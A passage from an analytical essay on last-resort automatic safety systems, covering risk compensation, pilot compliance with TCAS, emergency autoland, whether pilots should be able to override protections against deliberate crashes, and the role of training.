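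These figures already include the effect of any carelessness that leads to rear-end crashes. They therefore rule out full compensation for that type of crash, but not partial compensation. For example, if the brakes would have prevented 60% of rear-end crashes with no change in behaviour, drivers could have got into dangerous situations 27% more often and still had 49% fewer crashes. PARTS had no data on driving style and did not know whether the system was switched on, so its study can't show how much of the benefit drivers lost by being less careful.

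Another possibility is that drivers took their extra risks in ways that don't lead to rear-end crashes, such as taking bends too fast. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) examined all police-reported accidents from 2010 to 2018 involving vehicles registered in Texas, comparing versions of the same model that gained driver-assistance features in different years. The features, which included automatic braking and lane warnings, reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14% and accidents with other vehicles by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimated effect on fatal accidents with other vehicles was close to zero and very uncertain, ranging from a 22% fall to a 28% rise.

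The comparison is valid only if introducing driver assistance did not attract a different kind of buyer to the more expensive versions. Maheshri and colleagues found no sign of this in data on more than 200,000 vehicle owners. They also found no clear change in the distance people drove. Because they measured accidents in real traffic, their results include the effects of any change in how people drove in response to the technology. They still found a net benefit, but they too could not measure how much larger it would have been if people had not changed how they drove.

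PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that, among vehicles that hit the one ahead, those with automatic braking are overrepresented on bends and slippery roads and with older drivers. These weak spots are not necessarily evidence of carelessness. Overconfidence in bad weather could produce this pattern, but so could the shorter window for stopping on snow, which limits the system however carefully the driver behaves.

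### Skydivers and automatic parachute openers

Many skydivers carry a small computer that opens the reserve parachute if they are still falling fast near the ground. The best-known model, the CYPRES, was introduced in 1991. A typical setting for experienced jumpers opens the reserve at 750 feet if they are falling faster than 78 miles per hour.

Napier, Findley and Self (2007) examined US accident statistics in *Risk Homeostasis*. According to a summary on the skydiving site Dropzone.com, they found that as jumpers adopted the device, fewer died because they opened no parachute or opened it too late, but more died under an open parachute, typically by misjudging a fast landing. They took this shift as evidence for risk homeostasis.

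This evidence is weak, because skydivers were switching to smaller, faster parachutes in the same years. Some would probably have done so without an automatic opener, which does little to help in a bad landing and can cause trouble during an aggressive one. Parachutist's *AAD Activation During Swoop* (2022) describes a jumper whose automatic opener, a CYPRES, opened the reserve during a type of high-speed landing turn he had been flying for over ten years. A better test would compare jumpers who bought similar parachutes at the same time, with and without an automatic opener.

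Later figures also fit poorly with full compensation. *A Positive Direction*, the US Parachute Association's summary for 2021, records six years without a death from failing to open a parachute and seven without one from opening too low. Total deaths did not rise to offset this. By the association's count, they fell from an average of about 32 a year in the 1990s to ten in 2021. Training and equipment also improved over that period, so the device can't account for the whole decline.

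Some jumpers do rely on the device in an emergency. The maker's list of rescues, CYPRES (2022), includes a German jumper in 2021 who had released a faulty main parachute and could not reach the reserve handle because a jumpsuit covered it. At about 500 metres, the jumper decided to fall in a stable position and wait for the device to fire instead of tumbling while searching for the handle. Relying on the device in this way was hardly careless, since a stable position gives the reserve a better chance of opening cleanly. The jumper resolved never to jump with an open suit again, which suggests a wish not to repeat the experience.

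### The chevrons in the F-16

Auto-GCAS shows pilots how close it is to an automatic recovery with two chevrons on the head-up display, which move towards each other and meet when the recovery is about to begin. The test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed liked the chevrons because they could anticipate when the system would act. The researchers worried that pilots might also use the chevrons to take greater risks, since they could see how much room they had left. That would undermine the system, whose designers assumed that pilots would fly just as they had before.

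*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports first-year interviews with operational F-16 pilots about trust, the display and the system's effect on behaviour. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS but remained sceptical of it. One unexpected finding was that the display's chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations.

This supports the earlier worry but doesn't settle it, because Ho and colleagues reported only a possibility, based on interviews. A pilot could use the chevrons to fly lower, or to pull up a little sooner and avoid an unwanted recovery. To see which effect is larger, researchers could compare how close aircraft came to the activation point on similar missions with the chevrons visible and hidden. Even a bolder pilot might be safer overall if the system caught nearly all the additional mistakes, but the system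 would then act much more often and be less of a last resort.

### More guards, less security

Organisations can compensate too, even if everyone in them is careful, as the political scientist Scott Sagan explained in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He gave three reasons why hiring more guards, the obvious way to protect nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001, could leave a facility less secure: shared causes of failure, shirking and overcompensation.

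Among shared causes, he worried most about a guard who helps the attackers, because such an insider can defeat the other safeguards too. If one recruit in 100 were willing to do this, a force of ten would have a 10% chance of including at least one insider, and a force of 50 a 39% chance. Better vetting could lower these figures, but each new guard still adds some risk.

Shirking happens when people leave work to each other. Suppose an inspector misses 5% of faults when she knows nobody else will check. If two inspectors each relax because of the other and miss 30%, together they miss 9%, even if their mistakes are independent. Adding the second inspector nearly doubles the number of faults that get through.

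Overcompensation is risk compensation by an organisation, in which managers accept a danger they would otherwise have refused because there is an extra safeguard. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how this can lead to disaster when a single cause affects both safeguards. Engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The manufacturer's managers still recommended a launch, partly because, they wrote, the secondary ring would seal if the primary ring did not. But the cold affected both rings, and seven astronauts died when a joint failed.

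Sagan's argument shows that extra safeguards can do harm, not that they usually do. Whether they do harm depends on how much people relax and how many failures the safeguards share, so each case has to be assessed separately.

### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield fuel depot north of London is a good test case. Early on 11 December 2005, a storage tank overflowed while a pipeline was filling it with petrol. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded at 6:01 am, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days. Britain's safety and environmental regulators set out the causes in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011).

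The tank had a gauge that showed the fuel level in the control room and set off alarms as the tank filled. It also had an independent high-level switch, which was supposed to sound another alarm and close the inlet valves if the fuel rose too far. At 3:05 am the gauge stuck. The display showed a steady level while the tank kept filling, so none of the gauge's alarms sounded. The switch also failed, because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position and nobody had fitted one. The installers had thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

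Shared causes explain part of the failure. The gauge's several alarms all depended on one reading, although they looked like separate layers of protection. The high-level switch, the other main safeguard, failed for a different reason, but both were at a site where faults could go unrepaired for a long time.

Something like shirking was also involved. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. The switch's manufacturer did not make the padlock's purpose clear, the installers did not ask, and the depot's operators trusted the installers. Each company could assume another had dealt with the problem.

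The evidence for overcompensation comes from Vaudrey and de Salis, who noted that supervisors relied on the alarms to know when to act. This turns a last resort into an ordinary control. For example, a high-level switch that fails once in every 100 times it is needed will allow an overflow about once in 1,000 years if tanks reach it once a decade, but about once every eight years if staff let tanks reach it every month.

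The alarms had not necessarily made the supervisors careless. The depot handled much more fuel than in its early years, and supervisors had little control over the flow in two of the three pipelines that supplied it. They may have relied on the alarms because they lacked the time or information to do anything else. If so, removing the alarms would not have made the depot safer. But the backup let managers run a busier site without giving the supervisors better means of control, which fits Sagan's argument better than the idea that individual operators were reckless.

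### Trading halts in China

Stock exchanges use automatic trading halts as a last resort against panic. When an index falls by a set amount, trading stops to give investors time to think. Investors know the trigger in advance and can see how close the index is to it.

China introduced such a system at the start of January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5%, and ended for the day if it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the first day of trading, the index fell by 5%, then reached 7% about six minutes after the pause ended. On 7 January it reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening, and the market closed for the day before 10 am. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

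Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing explain in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) how a halt can cause the fall it is meant to stop. Their model has two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast company profits will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. In an open market, the optimists can reduce their debts step by step as prices fall. During a halt they can't sell, and bad news could ruin anyone still in debt. They therefore have to repay their loans before trading stops, so the price at the halt has to be low enough for the pessimists to buy what the optimists sell.

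This expectation affects prices well before the halt. The model predicts lower prices, larger swings and a greater chance of reaching the trigger than in a market without halts. That chance rises further as the price nears the trigger, which economists call the *magnet effect*.

The two days in January fit the model but don't prove it, because investors were already worried about China's currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The United States also halted trading on four days in March 2020, after falls of 7%, and a review for the American exchanges found no significant magnet effect. One difference is that investors in China had much more reason to hurry, since the second trigger there was only two percentage points below the first and closed the market for the rest of the day. The next American trigger was at 13%.

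Investors who rush to sell before a trading halt are trying to escape the safeguard, whereas a driver who follows too closely is relying on one. Investors also compete with each other to sell first, whereas pilots approaching a mountain have no such competition. In all these cases, people can see a trigger coming and change what they do before it is reached.

### When people are most likely to adjust

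People adjust more readily to a safeguard that they use often. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) observed taxis in Oslo and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely, but found no comparable effect for airbags. Drivers can feel what better brakes do, but most will never see an airbag open. They have even more practice with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance for long stretches. Telematics Wire's *IIHS study finds drivers significantly more likely to speed* reports that 95% of drivers exceeded the limit with this system or a more advanced version, compared with 77% when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control may still lower crash risk, because it keeps a longer distance than most people do. Users of a last-resort controller have much less chance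 to learn which risks it lets them take.

How careful people are also depends on the consequences they personally face. The Munich company's accidents fell once drivers had to help pay for them. A skydiver who waits for the automatic opener falls to within a few seconds of the ground, which few people would choose for convenience. Letting an alarm stop a pump has no consequences for the operator on an ordinary day. F-16 pilots may be somewhere in between. A 5 g pull-up is unpleasant, but the pilots Ho and colleagues interviewed did not think an activation damaged a pilot's reputation.

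A backup in one car may also make other drivers less careful. In the simulator experiments of *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving*, people drove a car without driver assistance through intersections. They took less care to protect themselves when they believed an approaching car had automatic braking. If that belief is wrong, neither car will brake automatically.

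A visible trigger makes it easier to use up the safety margin, because people know exactly how far they can go. This applies to the chevrons, the tank alarms and the trading halts, but much less to automatic braking, whose activation point drivers can't see. Even visible risks don't always change behaviour. Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, used sensor data to study drivers who held their phones at the wheel. Drivers held their phones about as much when they had more insurance cover, and when bad weather made doing so more dangerous. Risk homeostasis requires people to fine-tune the risk they take, which they can't do when they aren't thinking about it.

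Automatic braking therefore seems unlikely to make drivers much less careful, while an alarm that operators see every day and can use without penalty seems far more likely to have that effect. The F-16's chevrons are harder to judge because pilots can see them on every low flight but rarely experience a recovery. In each case, engineers can record how often people come close to triggering the system before and after it is installed. An increase would reveal compensation long before there were enough accidents to compare.

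## Do people let the system act, and who should have the last word?

A last-resort controller can't help people who switch it off, interrupt it or ignore it. F-16 pilots can turn off Auto-GCAS. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, gives instructions that crews normally have to fly themselves. Researchers have mostly studied Auto-GCAS by asking pilots what they think of it. For TCAS, they also have radar records of what crews did, which are much better evidence of whether people rely on the system.

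### What F-16 pilots say about Auto-GCAS

Lyons and colleagues surveyed test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base online and interviewed 15 of them for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots trusted Auto-GCAS because it could avoid false alarms, because they had seen it work in tests, and because its recovery was familiar. It rolls the wings level and pulls hard, as they had been trained to do. That familiarity may also help a pilot who regains consciousness during a recovery. The student over Arizona in 2016 woke up and pulled in the same direction as the system, only harder.

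Koltai, Ho and colleagues give a fuller account of the same project in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. The pilots said that Auto-GCAS never acted sooner than they would have. Reputation also matters a lot for a system that hardly ever acts. Some pilots had trusted Auto-GCAS before they flew with it because they respected the engineers, and they said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it.

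Some people in the Air Force disputed that reputation because they believed that ground collisions weeded out weak pilots, and that good pilots therefore didn't need the system. Its supporters responded by presenting it as an improvement in combat as well as in safety. The test pilots expected older colleagues, including those in senior posts, to be the slowest to accept it. A few also suggested that pilots from more hierarchical cultures would accept it more readily, but no foreign pilots took part, so this is only a guess.

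The 15 pilots were an unusual group. All were born in the United States and had flown with Auto-GCAS, and half had worked with it for two and a half years or more. Several of the researchers also belonged to organisations that had developed or tested it. A later online survey reached 142 operational F-16 pilots, who had less reason to feel attached to the system. Their trust varied with their personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. But only 17 of them, about 12%, had ever experienced an activation, so most were rating a system they had never seen act on their own aircraft.

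Neither these studies nor Ho and colleagues' first-year interviews with operational pilots show how often pilots turn Auto-GCAS off or interrupt a recovery. The Air Force could use recorded flight data to count the low-level hours pilots flew with the system off and the recoveries they interrupted. It would also need to record why pilots turned the system off, because doing so may be sensible on a mission the system would disrupt.

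### What airline pilots do when TCAS tells them to climb

European radar stations receive a message from an aircraft's transponder when TCAS issues a resolution advisory. In a study for EUROCONTROL, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used these messages to examine 1,176 first advisories that had lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond. The advisories came from twelve months of traffic in the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours.

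The study became known for finding that crews had correctly followed only 38% of the advisories and had responded to about a third by flying in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal and other outlets reported these figures when the first edition appeared in 2020. The international associations of pilots and air traffic controllers repeated them in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* and called the trend alarming.

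The second figure depends almost entirely on how the researchers scored the responses. Their original method, Method A, compared an aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed eight seconds after the advisory. But international standards allow a pilot five seconds to react, and then assume the aircraft changes its vertical speed gently, at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A level aircraft told to descend at 1,500 feet per minute needs 3.1 seconds to reach that speed, so a pilot who does exactly what the standards expect takes 8.1 seconds and narrowly fails the test.

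Aircraft that are already climbing or descending have even less chance of passing. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to level off, a pilot who responds as the standards assume will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute when the eight seconds are up. This matters because instructions to level off accounted for 65% of the advisories and nine in ten of the responses that Method A classed as opposite.

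After the first edition drew comments, the researchers added Method B, which allows for the reaction time and for the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory began. EUROCONTROL's aviation safety site summarises both sets of results in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*:

| | Followed after 8 seconds | Opposite after 8 seconds | Followed after 12 seconds | Opposite after 12 seconds |
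|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 38% | 34% | 55% | 17% |
| Method B | 55% | 1% | 54% | 1% |

*What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) had attributed the opposite responses to level-off instructions to pilots increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 1% in Method B. Most of these pilots were probably reducing their vertical speed, but too slowly or too little for Method A. EUROCONTROL's summary leaves open which method is better and suggests checking both against aircraft recordings. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, recommends Method B.

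Even so, by the more generous method, crews fully followed only a little over half of the advisories. An earlier EUROCONTROL study, reported by Fortune (2015), found that about 25% of pilots had failed to take the correct evasive action. In US radar studies, pilots complied with 41% of instructions to climb and 59% of instructions to descend. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different criteria, but none supports the assumption that pilots reliably follow TCAS instructions.

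Responses to climb instructions in Europe look especially poor. Even a crew descending at 1,500 feet per minute should be able to reverse to a climb at the same rate in about 11 seconds. Yet under Method A, only 21% of climb instructions counted as followed after 12 seconds, and 55% of the responses counted as too weak. The instructions that last 12 seconds may include a disproportionate share of poor responses, because TCAS can end or soften an instruction once the crew has responded well.

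Slow or weak responses do matter. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when crews followed the advisories correctly. They were also concerned about cases in which TCAS strengthened or reversed its first instruction because that instruction was not working. Crews failed to respond correctly in more than half of these cases, although there were only about 30.

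### Why crews don't follow the instructions

EUROCONTROL's radar data can't show what the pilots were thinking. One common explanation is that they can see the other aircraft and decide there is no danger. American crews are allowed to decline an advisory if they are certain they have the right aircraft in sight and can stay clear of it, or if they believe following the advisory would be unsafe. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots' association warns that the aircraft outside the window may not be the one on the TCAS display.

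This doesn't seem to be the main reason, because compliance was no better at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster and are harder to see. Above 29,000 feet, Method A counted 14% of climb instructions as followed after eight seconds and 72% of the responses as too weak.

Concern about aircraft performance fits those weak responses better, but it can't be the whole explanation either. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, notes that crews worry about performance when a heavy aircraft near its maximum altitude gets an instruction to climb. It advises them to do what they can, because even a weak climb is much safer than a descent. But a heavy aircraft has no trouble descending, and 75% of responses to *descend* instructions at the same altitudes were also too weak.

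Pilots may also have learned that most advisories are harmless. Nearly three quarters of the American advisories that Olszta and Olson studied may have been unnecessary. If a crew is about to level off anyway, an instruction to do so may not seem urgent. But the crew can't see the other aircraft's instructions, and when both aircraft are equipped, TCAS is designed for both crews to follow their own.

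Simulations of collision risk usually assume that crews are equally likely to respond to an advisory in every encounter. If crews respond least in the encounters where a response matters most, these simulations will underestimate the risk. This is another case of overlapping weaknesses, but here the pilot and the automatic system belong to the same protection layer.

Some aircraft have no effective TCAS protection. EUROCONTROL found that an average of 122 flights a day in the same busy airspace had TCAS out of service. About 50 aircraft a day flew in a mode that alerts the crew to traffic but gives no instructions for avoiding it. Fourteen aircraft flew without a working TCAS for two weeks.

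### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus introduced an automatic response on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory with the autopilot on, the autopilot flies the required climb or descent. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly it, using steering guidance on the main display. The crew can disconnect the autopilot and take over at any time. EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* discusses the function under industry best practice.

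Airbus also developed a function that makes some advisories less likely. If an aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude quickly and TCAS detects traffic nearby, the autopilot slows the climb or descent earlier than usual. This can prevent the level-off instructions that make up most European advisories, and it spares crews some of the unnecessary ones that might get them used to ignoring TCAS.

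If a startled or doubtful crew does nothing, the Airbus system follows the TCAS advisory automatically, whereas with ordinary TCAS the advisory is not followed. Suppose, pessimistically, that an advisory prevents a collision 95% of the time if the aircraft follows it fully and never otherwise. With 55% compliance, ordinary TCAS would prevent about 52% of collisions. If the autopilot followed the advisory in 95% of encounters, the Airbus system would prevent about 90%. The true gain is probably smaller, because a weak response often helps too.

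Traffic data haven't yet confirmed this benefit. EUROCONTROL found little difference in compliance between aircraft types, but it grouped aircraft by family, not by whether they had the automatic response. A fairer test would compare otherwise similar Airbus aircraft with and without it.

### The first emergency autoland

On 20 December 2025, a conscious crew let an automatic system land their aircraft. The two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air, without passengers, from Aspen, Colorado, to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver when the cabin lost pressure. They put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency autoland started by itself because the cabin pressure had fallen below a safe level, which can quickly make people lose consciousness. The system flew the aircraft to the airport and landed it safely, its first landing in a real emergency.

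During the flight, an automated voice told air traffic controllers over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system on and monitor it. They were flying in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. If they had taken over any one task, they would also have lost the system's help with the rest.

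This account came from the operator and presents the crew's decision in a good light, but it is plausible and the reasons it gives are sensible. The pilots could watch the approach and take over if something went wrong, which must have made it easier to leave the system alone.

The landing was clearly a success, but it may not have been a demand in the strict sense, because the pilots might have landed safely without help. If they would have, the activation was early by the definition used for Auto-GCAS, even though they welcomed it. People may judge an unneeded activation very differently when it reduces their workload than when it interrupts them.

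The false radio message did no apparent harm, but it could have mattered if controllers had assumed that nobody on board could answer questions or change the plan. The system can't reliably detect whether a silent pilot is unconscious or just busy, so it would be more accurate to announce that autoland is flying the aircraft and that the pilot's condition is unknown. Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights* reports that over 2,000 aircraft now have the system, so controllers are likely to hear such messages again.

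### The case for letting pilots override

In Colorado, the pilots and the system wanted the same thing. The harder question is what should happen when they disagree.

The strongest reason to let pilots override the system is that it may be wrong. The 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous a false activation can be when the crew can't stop it effectively. A pilot may also know something the designers didn't anticipate, such as an error in the terrain map or damage that means the aircraft can't survive a hard pull-up.

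The strongest reason not to give pilots an override is that the pilot may be wrong, or may want to crash. People make this argument about three different situations. If the pilot is unconscious, an override button does no harm, because nobody will press it. A disoriented pilot who feels level in a steep dive might stop a recovery that is saving the aircraft, and a pilot who means to crash will certainly try to stop it.

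Some arithmetic shows when an override is worth having. Let *q* be the share of activations that are real, and *w* the chance that a pilot wrongly stops a real one. Let *s* be the chance that a pilot stops a false activation in time, and *c* the chance that a false activation causes a crash if nobody stops it. If stopping a real recovery always leads to a crash, an override prevents more crashes than it causes when

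(1 − *q*) × *s* × *c* > *q* × *w*.

The case for an override weakens as a system becomes more selective. In the earlier example, only 1% of activations are real. If pilots stop 90% of false activations in time, and 1% of false activations would end in a crash if left alone, the override is worth having unless pilots wrongly stop more than 89% of real recoveries. If engineers reduce false activations until half of all activations are real, that limit falls to 0.9%.

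But selectivity isn't enough if the remaining false activations are very dangerous. If half of them would cause a crash, as might happen with a system that repeatedly pushes the nose down, the limit in the second example rises to 45%. Designers who want to remove the override therefore have to show that false activations are rare and harmless, which is hard to do for a system with little service experience.

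The value of *w* also depends on who is flying. A fighter pilot about to hit the ground has most likely blacked out or become disoriented. On a modern airliner, with two pilots and ground warnings, accidental dives into terrain are rare, so a larger share of the remaining dives may be deliberate.

### Deliberate crashes

In 2015 the first officer of a Germanwings Airbus locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Business Today's *Flydubai incident raises a question* cites aviation security expert Philip Baum as saying that the industry has lost more lives to pilot suicide than to terrorism since September 2001.

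*Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian account of a Wall Street Journal article, reports at least 800 deaths since 2005 in crashes that US officials confirmed or suspected were deliberate. The suspected cases include the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014, the China Eastern crash of 2022 and the Air India crash of 2025. More than 600 people died in those three, and local investigators have not concluded that a pilot caused any of them on purpose. The confirmed total is therefore far smaller, although it still includes the Germanwings crash.

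An automatic pull-up that the first officer couldn't switch off might have prevented the Germanwings crash, or at least delayed it. The aircraft was working normally and had plenty of room to climb away from the mountain. But pilots can destroy an aircraft in other ways. Air India's 787 lost power just after take-off when both engine fuel switches moved to cut-off. Whatever the reason they moved, a ground-avoidance system can't hold an aircraft up without thrust. To prevent every such action, designers would have to limit pilots' control over fuel, electrical power and much else that crews need in emergencies such as an engine fire.

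### The flydubai flight of 30 September 2026

The dispute became urgent after an alleged attack in the cockpit of flydubai flight FZ1073, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with more than 170 people on board. United Arab Emirates prosecutors say the co-pilot attacked the captain, Smit Machchhar, with the crash axe and tried to take control. The aircraft fell more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds, according to flight-tracking data in Khaleej Times' *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues* (2026).

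Gulf News' *flydubai incident* gives the attorney-general's account of the rescue. A pilot travelling on board to fly the return leg noticed the cockpit door repeatedly opening and closing. He used the access code to get in and found the co-pilot attacking the captain. With a cabin crew member and several passengers, he pulled the captain clear and restrained the attacker. The return crew then regained control and landed at Tabuk, Saudi Arabia. Other press accounts give more credit to Machchhar, who unlocked the door despite his injuries.

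On 9 October, prosecutors said that the co-pilot had planned to crash into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport and had used two earlier trips to study the route (Khaleej Times, *FZ1073 incident*, 2026). These are still allegations, and the legal process is not over.

If the prosecutors are right about the plan, an automatic system would have had difficulty stopping it. An aircraft on approach to Ben Gurion is supposed to descend towards the ground close to the terminal, and ground-avoidance systems are usually less sensitive or inactive near runways. A pilot who waited until the last part of the approach would be attacking where the protection was weakest. An automatic system would have had a better chance of stopping the dive earlier in the flight, since no normal flight loses 14,000 feet in half a minute.

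The rescue also weakens the case for taking control away from the cockpit altogether, because the return crew saved the aircraft by flying it themselves. If an automatic system had locked the controls during the attack and couldn't detect that the danger had passed, the crew would have had to depend on it, or on someone on the ground, to land. Reinforced cockpit doors have a similar weakness. Airlines installed them after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out, but they also protect an attacker who is already inside.

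### Boeing's plans

A week after the flight, the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing executives had privately discussed deliberate crashes as a leading cause of deaths in commercial aviation. According to Arvinte's summary, Boeing is taking the risk into account as it designs its next aircraft. Pilots would keep the final say, but new automatic safeguards could make it harder to crash the aircraft by accident or on purpose. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Prime's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of the same article, adds that Boeing would not discuss preventing deliberate crashes but said it supported legislation on pilots' mental health.

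A safeguard can make it harder for a pilot to crash a plane deliberately. For example, it might require several separate actions to switch off the protection and sound an alarm in the cabin when a pilot starts them. Another pilot or the cabin crew would then have more time to intervene. A determined pilot alone in the cockpit could still eventually defeat the safeguard.

This is one reason the number of pilots matters. Airbus has worked on letting a single pilot stay at the controls during cruise while another rests. Mike Whitaker, a former head of the FAA, called a malicious pilot alone in the cockpit a huge risk and the reason the whole concept fails. Airbus says it supports a two-pilot cockpit, and Boeing says it will design its next aircraft around two pilots.

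In 2006 Boeing patented a much stronger measure, an "uninterruptible autopilot" that nobody in the cockpit could override once it was on. According to Mint, it would detect a security breach, cut off the pilots' controls and hand the aircraft to a certified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. Boeing says it never installed the system on its commercial aircraft. One concern was that hackers might take it over, and a single flaw could expose a whole fleet, whereas a rogue pilot endangers one flight. The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety* also objects that no regulator has been willing to decide who would control the system.

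### Options between full override and none

Airliners differ in how much they let pilots do. Airbus aircraft normally reject commands that would exceed certain safety limits, while Boeing aircraft generally make dangerous commands harder to give but still allow them. Neither approach keeps a pilot from flying a working aircraft into a mountain, because the limits concern things like steep banks and low speed, not terrain.

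A stricter rule could require both pilots to agree before anyone disables ground protection. It would have stopped the Germanwings first officer from switching off such a system by himself. But if each pilot independently recognises a false activation in time in 90% of cases, both will recognise it in only 81%. The rule would also fail if one pilot were unconscious during a false activation, or if an attacker could incapacitate the other pilot and then work both pilots' controls.

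A better compromise may be to let any pilot interrupt a single recovery but require two to switch the system off. Either pilot could stop a pull-up immediately, as an F-16 pilot can now, but the protection would become active again within seconds unless the second pilot agreed to leave it off. Crews could still stop a false activation quickly, while a rogue pilot would have to keep interrupting the system all the way down. However, MCAS also started again after pilots stopped it, and that contributed to two crashes. An automatic restart would be acceptable only if the system first checked its sensors against an independent source and stayed off when they disagreed.

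## What do training and rehearsal contribute before the first activation?

Rules about who may stop a recovery are useful only if pilots know them before they need them. Boeing had not told the first 737 MAX crews about MCAS, so they had to work out what was moving the stabiliser while they fought it. For a system that hardly ever acts, preparation can serve four purposes:

- to teach people what the system will and won't handle;
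- to let them feel an activation, so that they recognise a real one;
- to give them practice in their own part, which may be to trigger the system, leave it alone or take back control;
- to expose mistakes in the procedures around it.

Learning a system's limits, experiencing an activation, making decisions and coordinating with others each need a different kind of training. A lecture can explain the limits of Auto-GCAS but can't show anyone what an unexpected 5 g pull-up is like. Sitting through a demonstration doesn't give a pilot practice in making decisions. A crew can practise alone for years without discovering that air traffic controllers expect them to do something different from what they've practised.

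### Feeling the system act

The test pilots who flew with Auto-GCAS saw it work repeatedly, and Lyons and colleagues concluded that this experience was a key reason the pilots trusted it. The researchers suggest that designers of other systems give users the same opportunity. Every pilot interviewed had flown with the system, so there was no comparison group, and the interviews can't show how much trust the demonstrations added. Most operational pilots have much less experience of the system working. Only about 12% of those in the later survey had ever experienced an activation.

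A demonstration can also mislead pilots because it normally takes place in a healthy aircraft with the system switched on. They learn that the recovery works but not when it will be unavailable. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto-GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively. An instructor could guard against this by also demonstrating a lock-out in a simulator. The pilot would lower the landing gear handle, fly towards a hill and see that the system does not intervene, as in the crash of December 2014.

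Pilots who have never felt an activation may also resist it. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The aircraft's stick pusher automatically pushed the control column forward to lower the nose, but the captain pulled back against it, and the crash killed 50 people. US regulators did not then require airlines to let pilots experience a stick pusher in the simulator, and investigators recommended adding that requirement. A demonstration would have made the push familiar, though nobody can say whether it would have changed what a startled captain did.

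In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, pilots reported that ground simulators reproduce visual illusions better than illusions of the body's sense of movement. One pilot estimated that simulators recreate the movement illusions convincingly only 10 to 15% of the time. Simulator practice may therefore teach an F-16 pilot what the chevrons and the recovery look like, but not how it feels to be certain that the aircraft is level when it is diving.

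### What 3,800 pilots reported about TCAS

The largest body of evidence on training for a last-resort system comes from a voluntary online survey on TCAS by EUROCONTROL and IATA. *TCAS RA not Followed* (Blajev, 2017) reports that 1,387 of the 3,800 pilots who responded had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. Of the 1,321 who answered a question about compliance, 194 said they had failed to follow an advisory or had not followed it precisely.

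Most of these pilots practised regularly. About 90% of those who had followed their advisory said they were tested every year, compared with 84% of those who had not. Blajev and Drozdowski also report in *TCAS RA not followed* that 75% of the pilots who had followed their advisory had trained within the past six months, compared with 64% of those who had not.

Of the pilots whose instructors usually warned them that a simulator session would include an advisory, 15% reported an advisory they had not followed in flight, compared with 10% of those who were not usually warned. Grouped by how they responded in flight, 58.5% of the pilots who had not followed their advisory said they were warned in training, compared with 46.2% of those who had. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 100 surveys.

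A EUROCONTROL poster, also called *TCAS RA Not Followed*, says that regular simulator training with realistic, unannounced scenarios "reduces the likelihood" of pilots not following advisories. That may be true, but the survey can't show that the training is the cause, because airlines that surprise their pilots in the simulator may differ in other ways. About 29% of the pilots who had not followed an advisory flew something other than an Airbus, Boeing or Embraer, compared with 19% of those who had. Of the advisories that pilots did not follow, 46% occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they followed. At low altitude, pilots are more likely to see a light aircraft nearby or to have little room to descend. If operators that fly mostly in such conditions also tend to announce their exercises, the survey would show the same pattern even if surprise had no effect.

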